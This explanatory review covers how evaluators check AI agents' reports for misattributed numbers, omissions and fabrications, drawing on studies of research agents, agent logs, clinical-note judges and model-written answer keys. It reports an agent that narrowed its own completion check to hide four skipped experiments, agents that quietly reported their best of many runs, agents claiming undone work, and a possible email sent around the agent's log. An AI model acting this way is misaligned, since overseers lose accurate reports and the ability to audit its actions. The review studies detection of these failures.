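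In one case, Claude Fable 5 left four of 45 planned experiments out of the script that launched its runs. It then built its completion check from that script's list instead of the original plan, so when the 41 listed runs finished, the check reported 41 of 41 complete.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, used the released files to check whether such failures were inventions or mix-ups. They first re-analysed all 540 of the judge's verdicts. The judge found that the code did not match the paper 52% of the time, that numbers were not traceable 38% of the time, and that results were hard-coded only 1% of the time. In typical failures, a paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320 (an overstatement of 25%), or ten repetitions when the agent had run nine (11%).

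The researchers then labeled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. They judged that 158 could be traced to the result the paper described and that 45 were not results. Of the remaining 53 numbers, which were unsupported, 47 (89%) existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and six had no source in the files. The sample was not fully random, and weighting to correct for this lowers the 89% to 81%.

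| What the paper reported | Where the number occurred in the files |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the new method | The standard deviation from a different run |
| A score of 0.9992 for the new method | The score of the method it was meant to beat |
| An average over three runs | The result of a single run |
| An error of 0.144 for one version of a model | The error of another version |
| A cost multiplier of 1.57 | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds |

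### Tracing a number to its experiment

A simple automatic test is to search the agent's files for the reported number. In the labeled samples, this test accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers because they appear somewhere in the files.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also tests whether the number belongs to the right result. It uses fixed rules and no language model. The program extracts decimals, percentages and numbers in scientific notation from the paper, then searches only the result files and logs that the agent's code produced, since a number in the agent's own prose is not evidence. Each number goes through three steps:

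1. **Value match.** The program finds every entry that rounds to the reported number. An entry of 0.87487 matches a reported 0.8749.
2. **Context score.** It compares the words around the number in the paper (C) with the words that label the entry in the file (E). The score is |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|). If C has eight words, E has five, and they share three, the score is 3/√(10 × 8), or 0.34. The best match needs at least 0.12.
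3. **Decoy values.** The program repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The reported number has to score higher than every decoy, so a match that any nearby number could have produced does not count.

The program certifies a number that passes all three steps. In one paper, an agent reported an entropy (a measure of disorder) of 0.8749. The best match was an entry labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a score of 0.38, and no decoy scored as high, so the program certified the number. Another paper gave 0.1000 as the result for an encoder, a component of a model. The best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, just below the threshold, so the program did not certify the number. The human annotators also judged that it came from the wrong source. A simple search would have accepted it because the value matches 24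 entries in the agent's files.

The context score does the most to prevent mix-ups. Adding it to the value match raised the share of accepted numbers that were traceable from 77% to 92%. The decoys did not improve that figure, but they guard against numbers that match by coincidence. On a further set of deliberately wrong values, the program certified 18.9% without the decoys and 1.3% with them.

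### A certified number and an uncertified one

Across all the labeled samples, the program certified 85 numbers, of which 78 were traceable (92%, 95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the passage from the paper and the three best matches, the same evidence the annotators had. The table compares the methods on the 129 numbers not used for tuning, 94 of which were traceable.

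| Method | Numbers accepted | Of these, traceable | Share of traceable numbers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the value anywhere | 127 | 94 (74%) | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 (89%) | 97% |
| The checker | 57 | 51 (89%) | 54% |
| The checker and Claude Opus 5.5 agree | 52 | 51 (98%) | 54% |

On these numbers, an acceptance by the language model was as trustworthy as one by the checker, and the model found many more of the traceable numbers. But the model also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the checker accepted seven. All 19 came from the wrong source, which is the error the checker was designed to catch.

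In the final test sample, 19 of the 31 numbers that the checker did not certify were traceable, so treating uncertified numbers as false would be wrong more often than right. The checker can miss a correct source when a sentence reports several results, because many of the words are unrelated to any one result and lower the score. It can also miss the source when neighbouring results in a dense table match equally well, or when an unrelated log entry scores higher. A reviewer can therefore accept the certified numbers and examine the rest, but should not count the rest as errors.

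### Mix-up or invention?

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the typical failure on this benchmark is misattribution, not invention. The split of 47 to six is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because an invented number would probably match something in the files by coincidence, and the annotators would then have labeled it as coming from the wrong source. When the researchers changed reported numbers slightly to make them wrong, 88% of the altered values still matched something in the files. The 1.57 that matches a timer reading may be an invented number that matched by coincidence. Other examples, such as the older method's score reported for the new one, look much more like real mix-ups.

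The six numbers that were not found are not necessarily invented either, since an agent may have calculated a figure without saving it or taken it from an earlier publication. The sample is small and comes from a single benchmark, and both annotators were on the research team. When the main annotator relabeled 20 numbers without seeing the earlier labels, 15 stayed the same.

The count of 21 honest papers depends on the judge. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, and it passed 12 on integrity, whereas GPT-6-Astra had passed six. GPT-6-Astra was also one of the agents tested and had the best results. Both judges found the fewest faults in the papers by OpenAI's agents, so the ranking of the developers is less doubtful than the pass rate.

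A judge that checks only a few numbers can also miss problems with the rest. The judge GPT-6-Astra gave Claude Opus 5.5 high marks for integrity, but the checker certified only 14% of that agent's numbers, compared with 63% for GPT-5.6-Sol. Only two or three of the judge's conditions per paper covered whether numbers could be traced. The researchers suggest that Claude Opus 5.5 reported its headline figures correctly and was less careful with the others, but they did not label enough of its numbers to confirm this.

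### Errors that lean in one direction

A number can come from the right experiment and still overstate the result, as in the agents' write-ups from InnovationEval, a test that the research group Epoch AI ran. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that the agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, and little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluators removed the disallowed selection.

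If an agent reports the best of 20 runs that have the same true score and vary at random with a standard deviation of one point, the reported score will be about 1.9 points too high on average. A checker that traced the score to its run would certify it. Because the agent always picks the highest score, the errors tend to be upward and do not cancel out over many reports. An evaluator without a list of all the runs can still detect the bias by repeating the chosen run.

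When a customer service agent gets an amount wrong, the direction of the error determines whether the customer or the company loses money. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tested 15 models on two benchmarks and used an LLM judge to look for broken rules. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary of the results, reports that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation, although the newest models broke fewer rules overall. This category includes more than mismeasurement, because a refund can be incorrect in its amount or because the customer wasn't entitled to one.

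The study weights violations by severity, with 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Its safety score is one minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, so an agent that breaks a rule in 10% of tasks with an average severity of 0.5 scores 0.95. The score doesn't show the direction of an error. An overcharge and an equally large undercharge lower it by the same amount if a judge rates them as equally severe, even though the customer loses money in the first case and the company does in the second.

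### A year of bookkeeping

Most of these tests cover a single task, so they cannot show how errors build up. AccountingBench, by Penrose Labs, had models close a real software company's monthly accounts for a year and compared the balances with a human accountant's. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month, but were later off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

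Errors accumulated as models put transactions in the wrong category and recorded transactions before fully understanding the source data. The models then struggled to correct the entries and eventually stopped trying, which led to further errors. A balance that drifted by 1% a month in the same direction would be off by about 13% after a year, so the monthly errors probably grew as well.

The models date from 2025, and newer ones may drift less. Models also made many category errors in a larger test that year by Digits, which sells accounting software. According to Public Accountant, none of the 19 general-purpose models tested classified more than 70% of 17,792 real transactions correctly.

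Comparing balances shows when the books start to diverge from the correct figures, but it can undercount errors. If a model records a £900 repair as rent and a £900 rent payment as repairs, both balances are still correct. An evaluator would have to compare the individual entries to find the two mistakes.

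## Why is an omission harder to detect than a fabrication?

A reviewer can find a fabrication by checking what is in the record, but an omission leaves nothing there to check. She needs the source to find omissions, and with it she could in principle find all of them. Yet in experiments from 2025 and 2026, language models acting as judges often missed omissions even when they had the source, although they were good at spotting invented or altered content.

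### Sampling from the record

A sample drawn from an agent's report, like one drawn from a ledger, can't include an item that was left out. The PCAOB's auditing standard classes this problem as nonsampling risk, which includes the risk of choosing a procedure that doesn't suit its purpose. Its example is asking customers to confirm the debts recorded in a company's books, which "cannot be relied on to reveal unrecorded receivables".

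The problem is most acute in monetary-unit sampling, one of five principal selection methods in the international sampling standard, according to ACCA's *audit sampling*. The auditor treats each recorded pound as a separate unit, samples pounds, and examines the items they belong to. Large items are therefore more likely to be in the sample. If the auditor spreads n sampled pounds evenly over a recorded total of B, an item recorded at b has this chance of selection, up to a maximum of 1:

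chance of selection = n × b / B

Suppose the payments in the report total about £100,000, and one of them was really £4,500. Its chance of being selected depends on how the agent reported it.

| Reported amount of a £4,500 payment | Chance with 20 sampled pounds | Chance with 200 |
|---|---|---|
| £5,400 | 100% | 100% |
| £4,500 | 90% | 100% |
| £450 | 9% | 90% |
| Left out | 0% | 0% |

The method works well for overstatements because an error that inflates an item also makes the auditor more likely to examine it. According to a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the original version assumes that all errors are overstatements and that none exceeds the item's recorded amount. Under these assumptions, if the payments behind 60 sampled pounds all prove correct, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the £100,000 is overstated by no more than about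 3/60 of the total, or £5,000.

The same sample gives no upper limit on understatement, because a missing payment could be any size. According to AccountingTools' *Monetary unit sampling definition*, auditors usually exclude zero balances from monetary unit sampling and test them separately, especially where omitted transactions may point to a completeness problem.

When evaluators start with the most prominent claims in an agent's report, they can miss a failed payment that the agent never mentions, because the report contains no claim about it to check. Starting there is still a sensible way to look for fabrications, since a false headline result can do the most harm.

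### Two histories with the same log

An agent's log has the same weakness as its report, and signing the log does not remove it. Zhao proves this for claims such as "every external email that the agent sent complied with the policy". An auditor's rule labels such a claim "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". The rule is sound if it labels only true claims "supported" and only false claims "contradicted".

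The proof rests on these assumptions:

- The agent and the team that runs it write the agent's log and may sign it. They can leave out actions but never record one that the agent did not take.
- An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it.
- The agent and its team cannot alter or forge the independent writer's records.
- A complete record contains every event of its kind in the period.

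Suppose the agent's log contains two emails, both approved. In one history, the agent sent only those two, and the claim is true. In another, it also sent a third email without approval and left it out of the log, so the claim is false. The log is the same in both histories, so a rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable".

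Signatures do not help, because the signed entries are also the same in both histories. A hash chain, in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, does not help either.

In Zhao's example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. For emails with attachments, its policy requires a grant, which is a permission from a separate authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment, and a person must approve it before the agent sends the email. The agent sends a document to a press address. Both its own log and the gateway's log contain the email, but the server's complete log contains no grant for it. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat interface, but that is not a grant. This one email contradicts the firm's claim for the whole month, even if other records are missing.

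A gap between two logs is harder to interpret because it doesn't establish that the agent did anything wrong. Elsewhere in the example, the agent's log is signed, passes every integrity check and lists three emails with attachments. The gateway's log lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no grant for the email, but the policy covers only emails that the agent sent. Zhao therefore treats the email as undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

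Zhao made up this example for teaching and ran no agent. The example also assumes that agents never log actions they didn't take, which is generous because agents have often claimed work they had not done. Without that assumption, the log would be even weaker support for the claim, because more histories would fit the same entries. The refutation would also be weaker, because the proof that the agent sent the press email relies partly on the agent's own entry.

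Zhao cites one experiment with real software, in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

### Judges that have the source

An LLM judge often receives the source along with the record, so the proof above does not apply to it. It has the information it needs to find an omission but may still miss one.

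In *AbsenceBench* (2025), Fu and colleagues gave models an original document and an edited copy, and tested whether they could identify the text that had been inserted or deleted. According to the summary in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the models identified inserted text with F1 scores of 86% to 99.5%, depending on the type of document, but did 56.9% worse on average with deleted text. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is because the models use a mechanism called attention to relate one part of a text to another, and a gap contains nothing to attend to. When the researchers put a marker wherever they had deleted text, the models recovered much of the lost accuracy. An evaluator can't add such markers without already knowing where the omissions are.

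Fox and colleagues studied a more realistic task, in which a judge checks a clinical note against the consultation transcript. AI scribes now write many such notes. In the terms used here, this is a report check, in which the note is the record and the transcript is the source.

The researchers could not use doctors' own notes as answer keys because all 98 notes they audited differed materially from their transcripts, with an average of about 7 discrepancies per note in one collection and 11 in the other. Instead, they had a model list the facts in each transcript and corrected each note to match the list. They then copied the corrected notes and removed, added or altered one fact in each copy. This produced 500 pairs of notes, 298 with an omission and 202 with an added or altered fact.

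Omissions were surprisingly hard to create because about a third of the facts recorded in the notes appeared in more than one place. When the researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact, a panel of models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts. Most of the rejected attempts left the fact somewhere in the note or made the note read unnaturally.

Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs, one for each combination of three choices. Each judge checked only whether the transcript supported the note (faithfulness), or also whether anything important was missing (completeness). It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. The researchers asked it either once or eight times, combining the eight answers.

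The main measure, the paired score, is the share of pairs in which the judge rates the flawed note below the clean one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

In practice, an evaluator has no clean copy to compare against, so the table also shows how often four of the designs flagged a single note.

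| What the judge checks, and how | Paired score, added or altered facts | Paired score, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness; yes or no; once | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness and completeness; yes or no; once | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Faithfulness and completeness; yes or no; eight times | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
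| Faithfulness and completeness; score; eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

None of the eight designs was usable for finding omissions. Some flagged many of the flawed notes but also about a third of the clean ones. The rest flagged flawed and clean notes at nearly the same low rate.

### Remedies that changed little

As the table shows, telling the judge to look for missing information mostly made it more likely to flag any note, whether or not something was missing. Asking for scores instead of yes-or-no answers made it flag fewer notes. Asking eight times slightly improved the paired score but didn't make the judge much better at telling whether a single note had an omission.

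The researchers also changed the prompt of a judge that their company uses in production. The original prompt included the statement "Omissions are NOT errors", and with it the judge flagged 16.4% of notes with an omission. Deleting the passages that excluded omissions lowered the rate to 13.1%, while adding an explicit instruction to report significant omissions raised it to 25.6%. All three versions flagged 12.1% of clean notes, so the instruction helped the judge catch more omissions without increasing false alarms. But the false-alarm rate was still above 10%, the most that the researchers consider usable.

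They then tried GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt in response to the judge's mistakes. In one trial, the best rewrite raised the paired score on omissions by 5.2 percentage points on the consultations used to select it, but scored 2.3 points lower than the original prompt on new consultations.

Fox and colleagues argue that these remedies failed because the question "is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing specific to look up. A judge can check a possibly invented allergy by searching the transcript for it, but to find an omission, it first has to come up with the missing fact.

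The eight designs could not reason before answering, which limits what their results show about current judges. When the researchers let one design reason at length, its paired score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67 on a held-out set of pairs. Its score on added or altered facts also rose, so the gap between the two did not close.

The main results come from a single GPT model. With one of the same prompts, a Gemini model scored 0.96 on added or altered facts and 0.68 on omissions, but it flagged 19.9% of notes with an omission and 2.1% of clean ones. Both models were therefore worse at detecting omissions than added or altered facts, but only the GPT model failed completely on single notes. The Gemini model could not run with reasoning turned off, so some of its advantage may come from reasoning.

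### Listing the facts and checking each one

Judges did better when they had a series of specific facts to check instead of one open question. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that works as follows:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. It finds about 39 per consultation.
2. Another model removes unsupported and duplicate facts, and grades the rest by clinical importance.
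3. A judge looks for each fact in the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

This is tracing that starts from the transcript. The researchers also found a way to do it with a single prompt. In an early trial, GEPA had produced a prompt that told the judge to list the transcript's facts and check each one. It worked poorly at first because the judge's reasoning allowance was too small for it to follow the instructions. With a large allowance, the judge gave nearly all clean notes 10 out of 10, so an evaluator could flag any note with a lower score.

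| Method | Paired score, added or altered facts | Paired score, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Suppose 20 of 100 notes contain an omission. The pipeline would correctly flag about five of them and wrongly flag about two of the other 80. The single prompt would correctly flag about seven and wrongly flag about five. Both methods would miss most of the omissions. The pipeline costs $0.45 a note, about ten times as much as the single prompt, but it identifies the missing fact. The single prompt only gives a score, so someone has to reread the note to find the problem.

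The list accounted for about a third of the pipeline's improvement. Giving it to an ordinary judge, while still asking for one overall score, raised the paired score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79.

An overall score can hide an omission because one missing fact among 38 barely changes it. On average, the pipeline found 95.3% of the listed facts in clean notes and 92.9% in notes with an omission. When the researchers used each note's overall score to flag notes, they caught 7.6% of those with an omission at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. When they used the same verdicts to flag any note with a critical fact judged absent, they caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

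The pipeline is weak at detecting fabrications. Its paired score on added or altered facts was 0.66, compared with 0.94 for the best of the eight ordinary judges. An invented symptom is not among the facts in the transcript, so the pipeline never checks for it. Vouching has the opposite weakness, since it misses omissions. Evaluators who use the pipeline therefore also need a faithfulness judge. The single prompt did not have this problem, perhaps because the judge also had to assess the whole note.

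Both methods did badly when a note stated a fact twice and the researchers removed only the main statement. The pipeline flagged none of these 57 notes, and the single prompt flagged four. These omissions removed less information, but the remaining mention was usually under a different heading, where a doctor might not look for it.

### How far the clinical results can be trusted

Fox and colleagues have a commercial interest in these results, because they did the study at Composo, where they build evaluation tools for sale, and they designed the pipeline themselves. They have published the benchmark, the judgements on it and the prompts, so others can check the work.

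The benchmark may also favour the pipeline, because both start with a model's list of facts from the transcript. A simpler method, with different prompts and a different model for listing the facts, scored 0.82 on omissions, so the pipeline's particular prompts do not fully explain the result. But this method also checks a list, and no outside clinician has confirmed that the benchmark's omissions are failures of documentation. The study's lead author, a physician, reviewed ten disagreements between the pipeline and an ordinary judge without knowing which method gave which verdict, and agreed with the pipeline every time.

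The methods behaved differently on 261 real notes from three commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of notes in which an earlier review had found no errors. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2% of these two groups. Some of the apparent false alarms may be notes with omissions that the earlier review missed. With a stricter cut-off, the single prompt flagged 32.2% and 5.2%, while the best ordinary judge flagged 29.9% and 9.8% at its original cut-off. An evaluator would therefore have to set the cut-off using her own notes, and might gain less than the benchmark suggests.

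Human reviewers may not share the LLM judge's bias towards errors that are visible in the note. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and had physicians review them. The physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. Fox and colleagues ran no human comparison of their own and call this one only indicative, because the task was different. If the finding holds more widely, replacing the LLM judge with a doctor would remove the bias but would not necessarily catch more errors in total.

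Other studies of judges have had mixed results. One team found that models performed at or slightly above chance when judging whether medical chatbots' answers were complete. Another team, studying mental-health chatbots, got the opposite result to Fox and colleagues, who attribute the discrepancy to differences in the task and the scoring.

### Finding what is missing from an answer key

Models also overlook omissions when they review answer keys. Chen, Chen and colleagues (*Judging Is Not Enumerating*, 2026) used keys that listed all the English words with a particular meaning, based on the dictionary database WordNet. They added two wrong words to some keys, removed two correct words from others, and left the rest unchanged. They then asked models which words to remove and which to add.

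| Model | Planted extras caught | Planted omissions restored | Words wrongly added per correct key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The two smaller models caught extra words six to seven times as often as omitted ones. The largest model restored more of the missing words, but it also added far more words to keys that were already correct. WordNet lacks some real synonyms, so a few of those additions may have been right.

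Chen and colleagues explain why omissions are harder to catch, even for a reviewer who can always tell whether a word belongs in the key. She can catch extra words by checking each entry, but to catch an omission she must first think of the missing word. If each round of review only removes entries, precision can improve but recall cannot.

A reviewer who can see every candidate should have less difficulty. To test this, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 lists of 15 words with a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter", and a key that was supposed to contain every word that fits. The model caught 94% of the extra words planted in the keys and 64% of the planted omissions. But it also proposed removals from 64% of the correct keys and additions to 54% of them. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 30 percentage points for extras and 9 for omissions, and the omission result is statistically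 indistinguishable from zero.

The corrected figure of 9 points may understate how well the model finds omissions, because a planted omission counts as found only if the model names the missing word, while any addition to a correct key counts as a false alarm. Extras were easier to catch than omissions with or without the correction, but without it the ratio was only about 1.5 to 1.

Chen and colleagues also examined 43,227 items from a school assessment system in which models wrote the answer keys and then reviewed them. An evaluator attributed 316 failures to answers missing from the key and 33 to wrong answers in it. This ratio is weak evidence because the evaluator repeated only 25% of its "fail" verdicts on such questions when it regraded the same items.

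### When models write the answer key

Models increasingly write the answer keys, rubrics and tests that evaluators use to grade other models. Chen and colleagues compared how well a model judges individual answers with how well it lists the full set. On 15-word lists, Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 score of 0.77 when it judged one word at a time, but 0.48 when it listed all the words that fit a rule. GPT-5.1 without reasoning scored 0.93 and 0.67.

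Reasoning closed this gap. GPT-5.1's lists improved to 0.98, the same as its judgements, and Claude Opus 4.8's rose from 0.88 to 0.96. Even a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters scored almost 1.00 without reasoning when it wrote the rule as a short program. Reasoning probably helps because the model can apply the rule to each word in turn, much as the clinical judges did better when they checked each fact.

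This solution requires a compact rule, and software tests usually have none. The author of a test suite has to work out from a written description what a correct program should do. Chen and colleagues had models write test suites for 164 programming problems and ran the suites on solutions already known to be right or wrong. Suites by the four Qwen models rejected 94% to 98% of the wrong solutions, but accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1's suites accepted 36% of correct solutions and Opus 4.8's accepted 44%. On a subset of 80 problems, reasoning raised the share of correct solutions that Opus's suites accepted from 49% to 79%, but did not improve GPT-5.1's suites.

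These suites rejected valid solutions mainly because of wrong expectations rather than missing tests. Of 164 suites written by Qwen2.5-14B, 70% ran properly but rejected the reference solution because an expected output was wrong. Some tests required an error message that the description never mentioned. Such a requirement is a fabrication in the list of the suite's requirements, but it causes an omission in the set of solutions the suite accepts, because valid solutions are missing.

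An incomplete answer key can harm training as well as distort agents' grades. Chen and colleagues trained a small model by rewarding answers that matched a key, and compared a model-written key with a complete one. On number questions, the model-written key contained 93% of valid answers, and using it lowered final accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. On synonym questions, it contained only 51% of WordNet's answers and lowered accuracy by 18.5 points. The larger figure probably overstates the harm, because the researchers used WordNet both as the complete key and to grade the results.

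Chen and colleagues had models generate ten word lists for each WordNet question, combine them, and judge each word separately, but the resulting answer keys were no better overall than those written in one attempt. The combined lists contained at most 55% of the correct words, and the models were poor at judging their own doubtful suggestions.

Discarding every test suite that rejected a program known to be correct was much more effective. For the Qwen and Llama models, this reduced the share of correct solutions rejected from 58–90% to about 5% or less, but only 13–39% of the suites remained.

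Replacing each wrong expected output with the reference solution's output made many of the other test suites usable. For Qwen2.5-14B, this raised the share of usable suites from 21% to 69%, and the repaired suites still rejected about 95% of wrong solutions. They also wrongly rejected 3.6% of correct solutions by Qwen models and 7.5% of those by other models, so some tests still depended on one style of programming. Both methods need a correct program to start from, which an evaluator may not have for a new task.

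## Are omissions tested less than fabrications?

When evaluators check what an agent says, they seem to test for omissions less than for fabrications, since they usually look for false claims. When they check what it did, they often seem to test for omissions more, since they usually look for the work that the user requested. The best evidence that omissions do more harm than fabrications comes from medical AI, but the figures depend heavily on how researchers count errors.

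### What under-testing means

If fabrications do more harm than omissions, evaluators have good reason to test for them more. Omissions are under-tested only if they make up a smaller share of the tests than of the harm:

- omission share of harm = harm from omissions / harm from omissions and fabrications
- omission share of tests = tests for omissions / (tests for omissions + tests for fabrications)

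A test that can detect both errors counts once in each group.

Suppose agents make 60 fabrications that cost £100 each and 40 omissions that cost £300 each. Omissions are 40% of the errors but cause £12,000 of the £18,000 in losses, or 67%. If half of the tests check for omissions, that is more than their share of the errors but less than their share of the losses, so omissions are under-tested.

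It is hard to measure what share of errors are omissions and what share of tests look for them. If evaluators rarely look for omissions, they will find few, and the small amount of testing will seem sufficient. The number of tests also doesn't measure how well they work, and LLM judges often miss omissions even when their instructions cover them.

### Counting papers by keyword

Reiter's February 2026 blog post *Dont ignore omissions!* reports a quick search of papers from two large conferences on language processing. At ACL 2025, 96 papers mentioned "hallucination" and none mentioned "omission". At EMNLP 2025, the counts were 64 and 1. In an early 2024 copy of the field's main archive, papers on hallucination outnumbered those on omission by only about five to one.

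ACL 2025 published well over a thousand papers, and at least one very likely used the word "omission" somewhere, so the search presumably covered only titles or abstracts. If the search of the older archive covered more text, that difference could explain part of the change since 2024.

Researchers also study omissions under other names. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) describes work on "recall", "information coverage", and "nuggets", which are important facts that an answer should contain. A search for "omission" could miss all of this work.

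However, a paper that measures "recall" may not usefully test for omissions. One metric in the same review divides the number of supported facts in a response by a fixed target K and caps the score at 1. If K is 35 and an agent correctly lists 35 payments, it gets full marks for recall even if it leaves out the one payment that failed.

*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) looks at tests of factual accuracy in long answers and reaches a milder version of Reiter's conclusion. It reports that most such work has measured precision, while "a thinner thread" targets recall. It cites five studies of precision and four of recall as examples. These are not a full count, but they suggest that the imbalance is much smaller than 96 to 0. Some newer methods measure both. *Beyond Precision* (2026), for example, checks an answer's claims against retrieved documents and measures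 how many of the relevant facts in those documents the answer covers.

Reiter suggests that researchers prefer to study hallucinations because hallucinations are better understood. Harmful omissions are harder to define, because a summary is supposed to leave out most of its source and the evaluator has to know what the reader needs.

### Harmful omissions in medical advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested 31 models on 100 cases based on real requests from primary-care doctors for a specialist's advice. A panel of 29 physicians rated how harmful it would be to take or not take each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. The researchers compared the models' recommendations with these ratings.

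Omissions account for 76.6% of severely harmful errors, though the paper's abstract gives this figure without limiting it to severe errors. Among harmful errors of all severities, omissions account for 50.2%, so models left out needed actions about as often as they recommended harmful ones.

The 76.6% partly reflects how the cases were built. If a program had recommended actions at random, 63.9% of its severe errors would have been omissions. The models' share was about 13 percentage points higher, so they did lean towards severe omissions, but less than the 76.6% suggests.

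The study also shows that testing for only one kind of error can mislead. A program that recommended only reassurance made 29 severe errors over the 100 cases, about twice as many as the best models. It would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only harmful recommendations.

o3 mini was the best model at avoiding doubtful recommendations. Of its recommendations that experts rated appropriate or uncertain, 69.3% were appropriate. But its recommendations were the least complete, covering every important action in only 28.2% of cases.

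In a 2026 revision with newer models, Wu and colleagues still found that omissions accounted for most of the harm, although they made up a smaller share of severe errors among the better models. The automated grader was very strict and often counted an action as omitted if a model had implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may have interpreted as outside the question.

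### How many errors in clinical notes are omissions?

In published audits of AI-written clinical notes, omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of errors. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compares its own results with these audits, which came from three teams. Biro and colleagues found 54% for one commercial scribe and 83% for another. Anderson and colleagues found 76.3% across five products. Kernberg and colleagues found 86.3%, but they had ChatGPT-4 write notes from transcripts rather than testing a commercial scribe.

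In their own audit of 565 notes by three commercial scribes, Fox and colleagues found that only 23.1% of errors were omissions. A model first searched the notes for possible errors. Two models then tried to refute each of the 5,898 it considered important enough, and a third decided when they disagreed. This left 618 errors.

The reviewers upheld 24.6% of the suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of the 1,284 suspected omissions from a dedicated search. They could check a suspected fabrication against the transcript, but for a suspected omission they had to decide whether the missing fact belonged in the note. If they had upheld 24.6% of the suspected omissions too, the search would have yielded about 316 omissions instead of 78, and omission would have been the most common error.

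One of the two models that had tried to refute the suspected errors later reviewed 40 of the rejected omissions. It judged that 26 were rejected because the missing fact was unimportant or not required in that kind of note, and ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

Fox and colleagues also applied four review standards to the same 1,295 suspected errors. The omission share ranged from 22.3% to 33.9%, and the share of notes with at least one error ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%. The review standard therefore explains some of the difference in omission share between audits, but not a jump from 23% to 86%. The audits also covered different products, and a person reading a note may notice different errors than a model does.

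*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a pilot in real clinics in which physicians rated 356 notes drafted by an AI scribe. They found accidental omissions in 18% of the notes, hallucinations in 11.5%, and accidental inclusions in 9.3%. Hallucinations and accidental inclusions, which both add content, were together about as common as omissions.

In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that could also see the consultation made 36 errors in what it recorded and 10 omissions. The audits therefore show that omissions are common in clinical notes, but their share of all errors varies too much by product and method to support a general figure.

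### Scoring commission and omission separately

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scores each medical answer separately for harmful statements (commission) and harmful gaps (omission). Six models each answered all 60 scenarios ten times. A physician wrote the scenarios, the reference answers, and a list of six to eight critical actions for each scenario.

In most scenarios, good care conflicts with a model's caution. In one, a patient has taken a high dose of the sedative alprazolam for three years and has ten days of pills left. Her psychiatrist has retired, her GP won't prescribe the drug, and she can't see a new psychiatrist for six weeks. She asks for a schedule for reducing the dose safely, because stopping suddenly can cause seizures.

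In what the paper calls the structured evaluation, Claude Opus 4.6 graded 785 answers, most of them from a pilot run. The table shows the average scores.

| Model | Commission harm (0 to 3) | Omission harm (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.09 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.60 | 2.28 |
| Mistral Large | 0.61 | 0.86 |

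The columns use different scales, so a higher omission score does not by itself mean that omissions did more harm. Gringras argues that the two scores rank models differently, most clearly for GPT-5.2, which did the least harm by commission but the second most by omission.

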